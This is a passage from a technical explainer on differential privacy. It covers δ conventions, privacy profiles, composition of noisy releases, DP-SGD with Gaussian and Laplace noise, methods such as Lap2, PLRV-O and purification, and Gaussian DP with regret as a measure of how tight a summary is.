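where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below z. For a count at ε = 1 and δ = 10^-5, the textbook rule gives σ = 4.84 and the exact condition gives 3.73, which is about 40% less variance.

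### Choosing δ

The conventions for choosing δ are meant to keep random exposures unlikely. If each of n people has a chance δ of exposure, the expected number of exposures is nδ, so δ should be far below 1/n. Gomez and colleagues report that people often set δ to 1/n^c for some c above 1, or make it cryptographically small. In machine learning, according to Kulynych and colleagues, it usually lies between 10^-8 and 10^-5. Ted compares such risks with the lifetime chance of being struck by lightning, about 10^-4, and considers a small enough δ acceptable in exchange for convenience.

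Another reason to keep δ small is that it grows quickly when a guarantee covers several people. *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* cites the standard rule that if a mechanism is (ε, δ)-DP for one person, then for a group of k people ε becomes kε and δ grows by a factor of (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). For a family of four at ε = 1, that factor is about 31.

The argument from nδ does not apply to Gaussian noise, because the mechanism never exposes anybody outright. Canonne says that the definition permits catastrophic failures, but the algorithms in general use do not produce them. The convention is still prudent for a reader who knows the budget but not the mechanism, though it makes δ depend on the size of the dataset. Gomez and colleagues list image classifiers with ε = 8 at δ = 10^-5 on CIFAR-10 and at δ = 8 × 10^-7 on ImageNet, a much larger dataset. Because δ is smaller on ImageNet, the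 same ε means a stronger guarantee there.

### The privacy profile

A data holder can describe Ana's count at σ = 2 as (2, 10^-5), but the same mechanism also satisfies (1, 0.007) and (0.5, 0.052), and every other ε has a smallest δ that works. *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* calls this function the privacy profile, δ(ε). Its value at ε is the probability, with the record, of all the outputs whose ratio exceeds e^ε, minus e^ε times their probability without the record. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) uses the common technical name for this quantity, the hockey stick divergence.

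Even a mechanism with a pure guarantee has a profile. For Laplace noise with a pure budget of ε, the profile is

δ(ε′) = 1 − e^((ε′ − ε)/2)

for every ε′ below ε. It reaches zero at ε′ = ε and stays there. The Gaussian profile is the left-hand side of Balle and Wang's condition, and it never reaches zero. The table compares the two for a count, with Laplace noise of scale 1 and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1.

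| ε′ | Smallest δ, Laplace noise | Smallest δ, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.393 | 0.383 |
| 0.5 | 0.221 | 0.238 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.127 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.00005 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.0000006 |

At ε′ = 0 the definition limits the difference between the two probabilities, so δ(0) is the advantage of the best attack. The Gaussian mechanism is slightly more private by that measure, but the Laplace mechanism is more private at ε′ = 0.5 and above. *Beyond the Calibration Point* (Kaissis, Kolek and colleagues, 2024) uses this pair to show that neither mechanism is better against every attacker. Choosing Laplace noise instead of Gaussian can raise an attacker's chance of guessing right by at most 0.5 percentage points, whatever the attacker believed beforehand, while the opposite choice can raise it by up to 3.4. This supports the common view that pure guarantees are stronger, but only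 slightly, and not against attackers who start near even odds.

### What one pair allows an attacker

Suppose a reader knows that a mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-DP and knows nothing else about it. The limits on error rates that Kairouz and colleagues proved, with 1 − δ in place of 1, then mean that at a false-positive rate of α, the false-negative rate is at least the largest of

0, 1 − δ − e^ε·α, and e^(−ε)(1 − δ − α).

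The two sloping lines meet where both error rates equal (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε). The advantage is largest at this corner, where it is 1 minus twice the error rate. This gives the limit (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1), which Kulynych and colleagues take from Kairouz and colleagues. At ε = 2 the limit is 0.762, and a δ of 10^-5 changes it only in the sixth decimal place. The limit is therefore almost the same for a Gaussian mechanism at (2, 10^-5) as for randomised response at ε = 2.

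No general formula could give a tighter bound, because a leaky version of randomised response reaches this one. That version publishes the true answer openly with probability δ and otherwise gives an ordinary report at ε, and its trade-off curve is exactly these lines. Someone who knows only one (ε, δ) pair has to allow for this mechanism, even if the data holder used a very different one.

A single (ε, δ) pair can greatly overstate how well an attack could work. In *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ!*, a guest post on Ted's blog, Kulynych considers a Gaussian mechanism with (ε, δ) = (2, 10^-5), which is Ana's count at σ = 2. The pair alone allows an attack that catches 88% of members while wrongly flagging 12% of non-members. The best attack on the actual mechanism catches 25% at that false-positive rate.

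Using more of the profile closes the gap, because the mechanism satisfies every pair in it at once and each pair limits any attack. Below are the limits that several pairs place on attacks against the same noisy count when the attacker accepts a false-positive rate of 10%.

| ε′ | Smallest δ | Highest true-positive rate this pair allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.197 | 29.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.052 | 21.7% |
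| 1 | 0.0068 | 27.9% |
| 2 | 0.0000094 | 73.9% |
| 3 | 0.0000000003 | 95.5% |

The true figure is 21.7%, so the pair at ε′ = 0.5 is almost exact for this attacker, but its δ of about 5% is too large to publish under the usual conventions. Pairs with a small δ give the least information about attackers who tolerate some false alarms, and more about attackers who insist on extremely few. Both low and high false-positive rates matter, because the lottery's advantage is only 10^-5, against 0.197 for the noisy count, yet the lottery is more dangerous at false-positive rates below about one in a million.

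The gap between the bounds on attack success from a single pair and from the full profile is widest at the larger budgets common in machine learning. Gomez and colleagues examined an image classifier trained with gradient noise (DP-SGD) at ε = 8 and δ = 10^-5. The pair alone would allow an attack to identify more than 99.9% of training-set members at a false-positive rate of 10%, while the full profile limits that share to 61%.

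### Why the pairs are hard to compare

A smaller ε normally means more privacy, but only at the same δ. Gomez and colleagues compare a Gaussian mechanism at (ε, δ) = (8, 10^-9) with one at (6, 10^-5). Their conversion table implies that, for a count, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.79 at ε = 8 and about 0.76 at ε = 6.

| | Gaussian at (8, 10^-9) | Gaussian at (6, 10^-5) |
|---|---|---|
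| Standard deviation of the noise on a count | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Largest advantage the pair alone allows | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| Advantage of the best attack | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Highest true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate | 14% | 15% |

The mechanism at ε = 8 adds more noise and is more private against every attacker. Anyone holding the less noisy count could turn it into the noisier one by adding a little more Gaussian noise, so the noisier count cannot contain more information. The difference in privacy is small, but ranking the two by ε gives the wrong order. Restating both at δ = 10^-5 corrects it, since the mechanism at (8, 10^-9) then has an ε of about 5.7.

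Comparing the ε of two mechanisms at the same δ does not always show which is more private. It does for plain Gaussian noise, because σ/Δ alone fixes the whole profile and two such profiles never cross. In training, the profile also depends on the share of records sampled at random at each step. Kaissis and colleagues plot two such mechanisms with different noise levels and sampling rates. Both satisfy (4, 0.08)-DP, but their profiles cross at that point and differ everywhere else.

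A δ of 0.08 is far larger than anyone would publish, but Kaissis and colleagues found the same effect at ordinary values. They started from a training run at (8, 10^-5) that sampled 1% of the records at each of 500 steps. They then raised the sampling rate and the number of steps, and added enough noise to keep (ε, δ) unchanged. For some prior beliefs, this cut the attacker's lowest possible error rate by up to 12 percentage points. An engineer might make the same changes to make full use of a graphics card, without changing the published budget.

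They also re-examined seven runs from earlier work, all at (8, 10^-5), in which the number of steps rose along with the noise. Accuracy peaked at a noise level of 3. Runs with higher noise were less accurate and also more vulnerable, relative to the run with the least noise. In another comparison, at (4, 10^-5), a similar change raised the limit on an attacker's success at reconstructing training records by 15%. Actual attacks come very close to that limit, so the extra risk is not only theoretical.

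### The case for the pair

A data holder who relies on a single pair will overstate the risk rather than understate it, and every attack in the examples above stays within the limits the pair sets. Kifer and colleagues liken a single point on the curve to one hair from an elephant's tail. The comparison is fair because one point describes so little of the curve, but the bound it gives is still valid.

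For some mechanisms, an epsilon-delta pair is the best guarantee available. Gomez and colleagues give two examples that adapt the noise to the dataset. Smooth sensitivity scales the noise to how much the answer could change near the actual data. Propose-test-release first checks privately that the data are far from any dataset on which the answer would be unstable, and refuses to answer if the check fails. Researchers have analysed both only with pure or epsilon-delta guarantees. An epsilon-delta pair also covers mechanisms that can fail outright, such as the leaky randomised response, which no single Gaussian parameter can describe.

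The epsilon-delta pair is also familiar. Canonne calls the guarantee "easy to parse", and people in machine learning have rules of thumb for it, such as treating an ε below 10 as acceptable. Much of the information a pair loses is also easy to recover. Someone who knows that the mechanism adds plain Gaussian noise can work out σ/Δ from one pair and compute the whole privacy profile. For model training, the reader also needs the sampling rate and the number of steps. Gomez and colleagues want to replace the pair as the standard, but they still recommend reporting ε at a fixed δ, together with the tightest guarantee available, when a Gaussian summary fits badly.

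## Repeated releases and why gradient training uses Gaussian noise

Laplace noise works well for publishing a single count, but training a model releases thousands of noisy results computed from the same records. Gradient training uses Gaussian noise mainly because of composition, the way the guarantees of separate releases add up.

### One hundred noisy counts

Suppose the data holder publishes Ana's count 100 times, each time with fresh Laplace noise at ε = 0.1. The noise scale is 10, so one published count reveals almost nothing about whether the true count is 40 or 41. The noise draws are independent, so the likelihood ratios of the 100 counts multiply and their logarithms, the privacy losses, add. Each loss is at most 0.1, so the total is at most 10, and the 100 releases together satisfy a pure guarantee at ε = 10.

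A guarantee at ε = 10 is nearly worthless because it permits an attack that misses 0.005% of members and wrongly flags 0.005% of non-members, an advantage of 0.9999.

The likelihood ratio only reaches e^10 if all 100 published counts are 41 or more. With Ana's record in the data, all 100 noise draws must be positive for that to happen, which has a probability of 2^-100, or about one in 10^30. In practice most of the evidence cancels out. On average, half of the counts land above 41 and each adds 0.1 to the total loss, while another 45% land below 40 and each subtracts 0.1. The rest fall in between and contribute less. After 100 releases, the total has a mean of about 0.48 and a standard deviation of about 0.98. It passes 3, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 20, in about one in 200 runs.

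For k releases, each at a small ε, the largest possible total loss is kε, but the mean is only about kε²/2. The standard deviation of the total loss is about √k × ε, so it grows only with the square root of the number of releases.

By the central limit theorem, the sum of many small independent losses is approximately normal. Its variance here is about twice its mean, as it is for a single Gaussian release, so the 100 counts together reveal about as much as one count with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. In Dong and colleagues' notation this is μ = 1, where μ is the distance between the two bell curves the attacker must tell apart. The best attack then has an advantage of about 0.38.

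This figure is an approximation that would be poor for a few releases at a large ε. It is least reliable for very rare outputs, because a Gaussian likelihood ratio has no upper limit, while the ratio for these 100 releases cannot exceed e^10. The figure can be checked here against randomised response. Kairouz and colleagues showed that anyone holding a randomised-response report can imitate any mechanism with the same pure ε, so 100 reports at ε = 0.1 are the worst case for 100 releases. Each report is right 52.5% of the time, and a guesser who follows the majority is right 69.1% of the time. This gives an advantage of 0.381, the most any attack on the 100 counts can achieve.

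Data holders can get an ordinary (ε, δ) pair from a standard formula called advanced composition. *PLRV-O* (Yang, Stout and colleagues, 2025) gives the total ε for k releases, each with budget ε, as ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1). The first term accounts for the spread of the privacy losses and the second for their average. For the 100 counts at δ = 10^-5, the total is 4.80 + 1.05 = 5.85.

| Method of combining the budgets | ε | δ | Largest advantage it allows |
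|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the pure budgets | 10 | 0 | 0.9999 |
| Advanced composition | 5.85 | 10^-5 | 0.994 |
| Gaussian approximation, one pair | 4.4 | 10^-5 | 0.975 |
| Gaussian approximation, whole trade-off curve | – | – | 0.38 |

All four rows describe the same 100 numbers. A better composition rule lowers ε considerably, but most of the improvement in the last column comes from keeping the whole curve.

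With Gaussian noise, the 100 releases are exactly equivalent to one release with a tenth of the noise, because the average of the counts contains everything the attacker can use and its noise is a tenth as large as the noise in each count. If the data holder had used Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation as the Laplace noise, about 14.1, the counts would have been equally accurate, and the best attack on all 100 would have had an advantage of 0.28 instead of 0.38.

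### Averaging attacks

Averaging repeated answers is the obvious way to remove noise, so it makes a good test of the composed bound. Huang, Zhou and Liao (2020), in *Unexpected Information Leakage of Differential Privacy Due to Linear Property of Queries*, built such an attack on Laplace counts. They assumed that the system stores its answers and returns the same number when a question is repeated, so their attacker varies the question. If the attacker knows 100 other people in the data, each question can count Ana and a different one of them. Adding the other 99 known people to each answer gives a noisy version of the same total every time. The attacker then uses a t-test to check whether the average of these results differs significantly from the total without Ana, and guesses "member" if it does.

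For 100 answers at ε = 0.1, their formula for the success rate gives about 53% correct guesses at even odds, compared with a limit of 69%. The test is set to flag 5% of non-members and catches about 11% of members, while the composed curve would allow about 26%.

Huang and colleagues tested between 4 and 29 answers with total budgets of up to 10. The attack did better as the total budget rose, but worse when they split the same total among more answers. The composed bound behaves the same way, because m answers that share a total budget are roughly equivalent to a Gaussian release whose μ is that total divided by √m. If 29 answers share a total of 10, Huang and colleagues' formula gives an attack success rate of 59%, and the composed bound is about 82%. Adding the pure budgets gives a bound above 99.99%.

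So the attack stays inside the bound, but it is a weak test of it. It checks for a change in either direction, although Ana's record can only raise the count, and its 5% limit on false alarms is strict for an attacker at even odds. An attacker who instead compares the average with 40.5 is right 64% of the time, but the average is a poor summary of Laplace noise because a few very large errors can move it a long way. Guessing "member" when most of the 100 answers are above 40.5 succeeds 68.6% of the time, an advantage of 0.373. The best attack on these counts therefore has an advantage between 0.373 and 0.381.

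Huang and colleagues drew a more alarming conclusion, that the attacker can use far more budget than the data holder notices, but they misapplied a rule called parallel composition. Under this rule, releases about separate groups of people together use only as much budget as the one that uses the most. They argued that if Ana is absent, the 100 questions concern 100 separate groups, so the system deducts budget for only one of them. But every question covers Ana if she is present, and the guarantee has to hold in that case too, so the system must deduct budget for all 100. A system that deducted less when Ana was absent would be using the private data to decide how much to deduct. In their attack, such a system stops answering only if Ana is present, which reveals whether she is. A correct system stops at the same point in either case.

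### Training with noisy gradients

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) applies the same idea to training a model. Ordinary training repeatedly computes a gradient for each example, a list with one number per model parameter that indicates how to change the parameters to reduce the error on that example. It then moves the parameters a small step in the average direction. Martin Abadi and six co-authors published the version for neural networks in 2016. DP-SGD changes ordinary training as follows, with settings that Mohammady, Yang and colleagues (2026) used in *LAP2* for a small network that recognises handwritten digits.

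1. At each step the software picks a random batch of examples. In this run, each of the 60,000 images had a 0.43% chance of selection, so a batch held about 258.
2. It computes a gradient for every example in the batch and clips it. If the gradient's L2 norm is above a threshold C, here 1, the software shrinks the whole gradient until its norm equals C. A gradient below the threshold stays as it is. Adding or removing one example can now change the sum by at most C.
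3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds one draw of Gaussian noise to each number in the sum. The standard deviation is σ × C, where σ is the noise multiplier.
4. It divides the noisy sum by the batch size and updates the model. This run repeated the process 5,860 times, so each image took part about 25 times.
5. A program called an accountant computes the guarantee for all the steps together from the sampling rate, σ and the number of steps.

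Random batches contribute much of the privacy, provided the attacker does not know which examples each step used. In most steps, the target's record is not in the batch and so has no effect on the output.

The accountant in the 2016 work, the moments accountant, measures this through averages of the privacy loss. For a number λ, it computes α(λ), the logarithm of the average of e^(λ × loss). These values add from step to step, even when each step depends on the model produced by the previous ones. The chance that the total loss exceeds ε is at most e^(α(λ) − λε), so setting this equal to δ gives

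ε = (α(λ) + ln(1/δ))/λ.

The accountant tries many values of λ and keeps the smallest ε. With a sampling rate of ζ and Gaussian noise, one step at λ = 1 costs

α(1) = ln(1 + ζ²(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

The amount each step adds to the privacy total grows roughly with the square of the sampling rate. At σ = 1, a step that uses every example adds 1, while a step that samples 1% of them adds about 0.00017.

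With 1,000 steps, σ = 1 and δ = 10^-5, ε would be over 600 if every step used all the data. If every step samples 1% of the examples, the best choice is λ = 7, where α totals about 6.3 over the 1,000 steps. The formula then gives ε = (6.3 + 11.5)/7, or about 2.5. A newer conversion from α to ε, used by Mohammady and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, gives 2.1 for the same training run. Other accountants compute the distribution of the total privacy loss numerically and can give a lower ε still. A published ε therefore depends partly on the accountant, and also on the sampling method, since these formulas assume that each example enters a batch independently of the others.

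A larger λ would reduce the ln(1/δ)/λ term further, but with Gaussian noise α(λ) eventually rises sharply. In this example, α(λ) for a single step is 0.006 at λ = 7 and 46 at λ = 15. Mohammady and colleagues call the resulting limit a "privacy wall" and cite it as part of their argument for trying other kinds of noise.

### Why the L2 norm matters

Clipping by L2 norm suits Gaussian noise because the noise has no preferred direction. To decide whether the target's gradient is in the sum, the attacker only needs the component of the output that lies along that gradient, because the other directions contain only noise. The test is therefore as hard as a test on a single number that shifts by the clipping norm C, however many parameters the model has.

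Laplace noise has no such symmetry. Its largest possible privacy loss is the L1 norm of the target's gradient divided by the noise scale. In a model with d parameters, a gradient with an L2 norm of C can have an L1 norm as large as √d × C, which it reaches when all its entries are equally large. √d is about 160 for the digit network, which has 26,000 parameters, and about 11,000 for RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million. To keep a pure guarantee, the data holder must either add √d times as much noise or clip each gradient to an L1 norm of C.

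Clipping by L1 norm destroys most of the information in the gradients. Mohammady and colleagues compared the regions of gradients that L1 and L2 clipping leave unchanged. With only 20 parameters, the L1 region is about 60 billion times smaller than the L2 region. In their digit experiment at ε = 0.88, a network trained with standard Laplace noise classified 16% of images correctly, compared with 96% for Gaussian noise.

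A pure guarantee over many steps requires even more noise, because advanced composition needs a δ. For a total of ε over T steps, each step can use only ε/T, so the noise grows in proportion to T as well as √d.

The penalty depends on how many of the released values one record can change. In a table where each person belongs to one cell, adding a person changes one count by 1, so the L1 and L2 sensitivities are both 1, however many cells there are. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) use such tables in *Purifying Approximate Differential Privacy with Randomized Post-processing* to argue that the poor accuracy of pure guarantees is often a myth. At ε = 1, Laplace noise has a variance of 2, while Gaussian noise at δ = 10^-5 has a variance of about 14. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Gaussian noise, because the Gaussian release at that ε protects people much better. The best attack on it has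 an advantage of 0.11, against 0.39 for the Laplace release. But anyone who has to meet a stated ε still gets more accurate counts with Laplace noise.

By contrast, a gradient spread over millions of parameters behaves much like the 100 counts. Each coordinate contributes a tiny loss, and the total reaches its maximum only if the noise falls on the same side in every coordinate. Once a small δ covers such events, the losses mostly cancel and the √d factor disappears. Laplace noise of scale b then gives about the same protection as Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of b. But its standard deviation is 1.41 × b, so it is 41% noisier for the same privacy, as it was for the 100 counts.

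For a single release of one number, some noise distributions are more accurate than the Gaussian. *Mind the Gap* (Liu, Selvi and Wiesemann, 2026) notes that truncated Laplace noise, which never exceeds a fixed limit, has a smaller average error at the same ε and δ. At moderate and large ε, common mechanisms such as Gaussian and truncated Laplace noise can have several times the minimum achievable error. The paper's own mechanism mixes several Gaussian distributions centred one sensitivity apart and roughly halves the error of plain Gaussian noise. Liu, Selvi and Wiesemann also give reasons why Gaussian noise remains the default: its guarantees compose tightly, almost all of it lies within three standard deviations of zero, and, unlike truncated noise, it can't produce outputs that prove membership outright. Their mechanism covers only one-dimensional quantities, so it doesn't apply to gradients.

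### Attempts to bring Laplace noise back

Mohammady and colleagues designed Lap2 to combine L2 clipping with Laplace noise. It calculates α(λ) separately for each parameter and adds the results. The actual gradient is private, so the accountant uses a worst-case list of entries instead. The largest k entries of a gradient with L2 norm C can add up to at most √k × C. The list therefore starts with C, 0.41C and 0.32C, and its first k entries always add up to exactly √k × C. Mohammady and colleagues proved that the sum of the α values for this list is at least as large as for any gradient with an L2 norm of at most C.

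The result is an epsilon-delta guarantee, with δ = 10^-5 in the image experiments. Lap2 uses the noise of the pure mechanism, but a pure guarantee would still require the √d factor. The table gives some of the test accuracies. In SST-2, a model classifies a sentence as positive or negative, and in QNLI it decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, so guessing gets about 50% on either. The first two models were pretrained on public data, and the private training only adapted them to the task.

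| Task and model | ε | Gaussian | Standard Laplace (L1 clipping) | Lap2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, RoBERTa-base | 0.54 | 87.16% | 48.97% | 87.88% |
| SST-2, RoBERTa-base | 0.91 | 89.23% | 50.15% | 89.14% |
| SST-2, RoBERTa-base | 1.16 | 89.65% | 50.21% | 83.32% |
| QNLI, RoBERTa-base | 0.52 | 80.41% | 49.97% | 60.87% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, vision transformer | 0.5 | 96.90% | 47.04% | 98.18% |
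| Handwritten digits, small network | 0.88 | 96.08% | 16.44% | 93.29% |

Lap2 makes Laplace noise usable, and in the first row it beats Gaussian noise by 0.72 points. That is 13 of the 1,821 sentences in the SST-2 test set, which is within sampling error. Lap2 also did worse at ε = 1.16 than at 0.54, even though the larger budget requires less noise, which suggests that results vary considerably between runs. On QNLI at ε = 0.52, it scored almost 20 points below Gaussian noise. Mohammady and colleagues write that adding up millions of coordinates inflates the bound, so the method should work best on small and medium models. Yet Gaussian noise consistently did better on their small networks.

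Lap2's accounting is also questionable because its formula treats each coordinate as if it had its own random batch. In fact, at each step the target's example is either in the batch and affects every coordinate, or absent and affects none. For RoBERTa-base with a noise scale equal to C and 1% sampling, the formula gives an α(15) of about 0.07 per step, but the true value for a gradient spread evenly over the parameters is about 46, the same as for Gaussian noise. Lap2 therefore still faces the high privacy wall it seems to avoid. The worst-case list has the opposite effect, overstating the loss at small λ, so the reported ε values could be too high or too low. They are most likely to be too low at small sampling rates, where the accountant relies on large values of λ.

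Yang and colleagues, many of whom also worked on Lap2, tried to design the noise itself. Their method, PLRV-O, draws a random scale, then draws Laplace noise with that scale. The reciprocal of the scale follows a gamma distribution with two adjustable parameters. The software searches for the parameters and clipping threshold that give the largest ratio of threshold to average noise size while keeping the computed ε within the target. For one vision model at ε = 1.7, the search gave a clipping threshold of 10 and an average noise size of 8.58.

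PLRV-O reports much larger gains than Lap2. A vision transformer adapted to CIFAR-10 reached 94.03% accuracy at ε of about 0.5, against 83.93% with Gaussian noise. RoBERTa-large reached 92.20% on SST-2 at ε of about 0.2, where the Gaussian version did no better than guessing. But Lap2 reports 96.90% with Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5, also with a vision transformer. The two Gaussian figures are not strictly comparable, because the number of steps and the sampling rate differed. Still, a 13-point difference between the two papers' Gaussian baselines makes the claimed 10-point gain weak evidence for PLRV-O. PLRV-O also adds the α values of separate coordinates in the same way as Lap2, so its ε values are open to the same doubt. Like Lap2, it gives an epsilon-delta guarantee.

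### Removing δ after training

Lin and colleagues developed a method they call purification, which converts an epsilon-delta guarantee into a pure one by modifying the trained parameters after ordinary training. With a small probability ω, the method replaces the parameters with a random point from the region of allowed parameters. Whether or not it replaces them, it then adds a little Laplace noise. If the training satisfied (ε, δ)-DP and the noise uses a further budget of ε′, the final model has a pure guarantee at ε + ε′.

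The extra steps remove δ by hiding the outputs for which the ε bound fails. Suppose that including Ana's record gives training an extra probability δ of landing on one point. To hide this, the added noise must spread that probability over a neighbourhood where the random replacements already put about as much. The volume of a neighbourhood of radius r in d dimensions is proportional to r^d, so the noise must reach about (δ/ω)^(1/d) of the region's width. With one parameter and a tiny δ, that distance is tiny. With 1,000 parameters, δ = 10^-5 and ω = 1%, it is about 99% of the width, and the noise would erase the model. Lin and colleagues show with an example that this conversion is close to the best possible.

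The noise stays small only if δ shrinks exponentially with the number of parameters. For n records and a region of diameter C, Lin and colleagues set ω = 1/n² and

δ = 2ω/(16Cdn²)^d.

With 10 parameters, 10,000 records and C = 1, this is about 2 × 10^-110. For the digit network with 26,000 parameters, δ would have almost 400,000 zeros after the decimal point. Training can still meet such a target because Gaussian noise grows only with the square root of ln(1/δ). The noise is about 5 times larger than at δ = 10^-5 in the first case and about 280 times larger in the second.

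Lin and colleagues proved error rates for convex losses, such as those used in linear and logistic regression, where every local minimum is also a global minimum. The error is the model's average loss on the training data minus the lowest achievable average. The rates below assume that the parameters lie in a region of diameter 1 and that the loss changes at most as fast as the parameters do. They leave out constants and most logarithms. The last column is for a million records, 100 parameters and ε = 1.

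| Method | Guarantee | Error rate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD with Gaussian noise, δ = 10^-5 | (ε, δ) | √(d ln(1/δ))/(nε) | 0.00003 |
| Gradient descent with Laplace noise | pure | √(d/(nε)) | 0.01 |
| Purified DP-SGD | pure | d/(nε) | 0.0001 |
| Exponential mechanism | pure | d/(nε) | 0.0001 |

The exponential mechanism draws the parameters at random, favouring those with a low loss, and achieves the best possible error rate for a pure guarantee. Its running time grows at least as fast as d⁴n³, which is impractical at this size. Purified DP-SGD matches its error, up to logarithmic factors, in a running time of about n²ε^(3/2) + d. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, the error of purified DP-SGD falls faster, in proportion to d²/(n²ε²).

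Purification is therefore practical for convex models with far fewer parameters than nε, such as a logistic regression with a few hundred features and a million records. In the table's scaling, the error is at most 1 anywhere in the region, but at ε = 1 the rate before the omitted factors is already about 0.4 for a model as large as the digit network with 60,000 records, and about 2,000 for RoBERTa-base on the roughly 60,000 training sentences of SST-2. The theorem also doesn't cover neural networks, because they are not convex, and Lin and colleagues leave deep learning to future work.

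## The Gaussian parameter mu and the tightness of each summary

The privacy guarantee for a neural network trained with noisy gradients still includes a δ, and only a full trade-off curve describes that guarantee exactly. Dong and colleagues' μ (mu), the distance between the centers of two bell curves with standard deviation 1, can approximate that curve and serve as the privacy budget.

### A guarantee measured against two bell curves

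A mechanism satisfies μ-GDP (Gaussian differential privacy) if using its output to tell any two neighbouring datasets apart is at least as hard as telling whether a single number was drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. At μ = 0 the two distributions are identical, so an attacker can only guess.

The attacker's best strategy is to guess μ, which stands for "member", whenever the number exceeds a threshold t. The false-positive rate is then α = 1 − Φ(t), so t = Φ⁻¹(1 − α), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The attacker misses a member when a draw centred on μ falls below t, which has probability Φ(t − μ). The trade-off curve is therefore

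f_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ).

A mechanism is μ-GDP if its own curve lies on or above this one at every false-positive rate.

For a plain Gaussian mechanism the two curves are identical, with μ = Δ/σ. Ana's count at σ = 2 has μ = 0.5. At a 10% false-positive rate t is 1.28, and the formula gives a false-negative rate of Φ(0.78), or 78.3%, which matches the earlier result from the privacy profile. In *A Unified Interpretation of the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, Kaissis, Knolle and colleagues (2022) call Δ/σ the sensitivity index and interpret it as a signal-to-noise ratio in which the target's record is the signal. They also link it to the area under the ROC curve, a common score for classifiers. Here that area is the chance that a random member looks more like a member than a random non-member does. It is 0.5 for blind guessing and about 0.64 for Ana's count.

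The privacy profile, which gives a valid δ for every ε, can also be computed from μ. The formula in *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) is Balle and Wang's condition with μ in place of Δ/σ. Under composition, the total μ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the individual μ values. For example, one hundred Gaussian counts with σ = 10 have μ = 0.1 each and μ = 1 together.

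### From a training run to a value of μ

DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, but its exact trade-off curve is not Gaussian. The target's record is in some batches and absent from others, so the output of a step follows a mixture of two bell curves. Gomez and colleagues propose a procedure that finds a safe μ for a DP-SGD run and then checks how loose the resulting summary is.

1. Compute the exact trade-off curve with a numerical accountant.
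2. Find the smallest μ whose curve f_μ lies on or below the exact curve everywhere.
3. Measure the gap between the two curves as a single number, the regret.

The first step relies on a method that *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* (Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz, 2021) made fast enough for long training runs. Its accountant takes the distribution of the privacy loss in one training step, cuts off the extreme tails and rounds the rest to a fine grid. The losses of separate steps add, so it can then compute the distribution of the total with the fast Fourier transform. It returns upper and lower bounds on ε that are nearly equal. Other accountants use Rényi divergences or the central limit theorem, and *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) surveys them.

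The second step only requires checking the corners of the accountant's curve, because the curve is made of short straight pieces and f_μ is convex. At each corner, with error rates α and β, the software computes Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β), and the largest result is μ. Between two corners, f_μ stays at or below the straight line joining its values at those corners, and that line is at or below the accountant's curve.

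The same calculation works for Ana's count with Laplace noise at ε = 1. The difference is 1.03 where both error rates are 30.3%, 0.90 where the false-positive rate is 18.4%, and 0.40 where it is 1%. The maximum is 1.03, so this Laplace mechanism is 1.03-GDP.

Gomez and colleagues report that the whole procedure takes seconds on an ordinary computer. They tested it on runs in which each example enters each batch independently. The exact curve is harder to compute under random allocation, which puts each example in one randomly chosen batch per pass through the data. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds for that curve. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) cuts the numerical analysis in one test from about an hour to 0.06 seconds, which makes the first step practical for random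 allocation too.

### Regret as the attacker's error

Kaissis and colleagues introduced regret in their 2024 paper on comparing mechanisms, where they call it the Δ-divergence. If an attacker believes, before seeing the output, that the target is a member with probability p, then an attack with error rates α and β is wrong with probability (1 − p)α + pβ. The attacker chooses the point on the trade-off curve that minimizes this probability, which gives the minimum error for that p.

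A summary such as ε or μ has its own trade-off curve, which lies on or below the exact one, so the minimum error it implies can be smaller than the attacker's true minimum. The regret is the largest gap between these two minimum errors over all values of p. The table shows the minimum error for Ana's count with Laplace noise at ε = 1.

| Attacker's prior belief | Actual minimum error | Minimum error implied by ε = 1 | Minimum error implied by μ = 1.03 |
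|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30.3% | 26.9% | 30.3% |
| 26.9% | 26.9% | 26.9% | 23.2% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 9.8% |

The pure guarantee is loosest at even odds, where the error is half of 1 minus the advantage. With ε = 1, the guarantee permits an advantage of 0.4621, but the best attack achieves 0.3935. The regret is half the gap, or 3.43%.

The regret for μ is largest when the attacker's initial belief that the target is a member is 26.9% or, by symmetry, 73.1%. At ε = 1, Laplace noise can raise a belief of 26.9% to at most 50%, so this attacker does no better than always guessing "non-member", and is wrong 26.9% of the time. Gaussian noise sometimes gives the attacker stronger evidence. With μ = 1.03, the attacker's error would fall to 23.2%, so the regret is 3.70%.

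Geometrically, regret is the smallest distance by which one must shift the exact curve both left and down to bring it on or below the summary's curve. Kaissis and colleagues proved that, on this scale, a mechanism's distance from perfect privacy is half the best attack's advantage, and its distance from no privacy is the attacker's minimum error at even odds. These two distances always add up to 0.5. A summary's regret therefore cannot exceed the attacker's minimum error at even odds, and a regret close to that value means the summary rules out almost nothing.

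Gomez and colleagues suggest treating μ as a practically complete description when the regret is below 1%. They prove that the advantage implied by μ then exceeds the true advantage by at most 2 percentage points.

### How closely each summary fits

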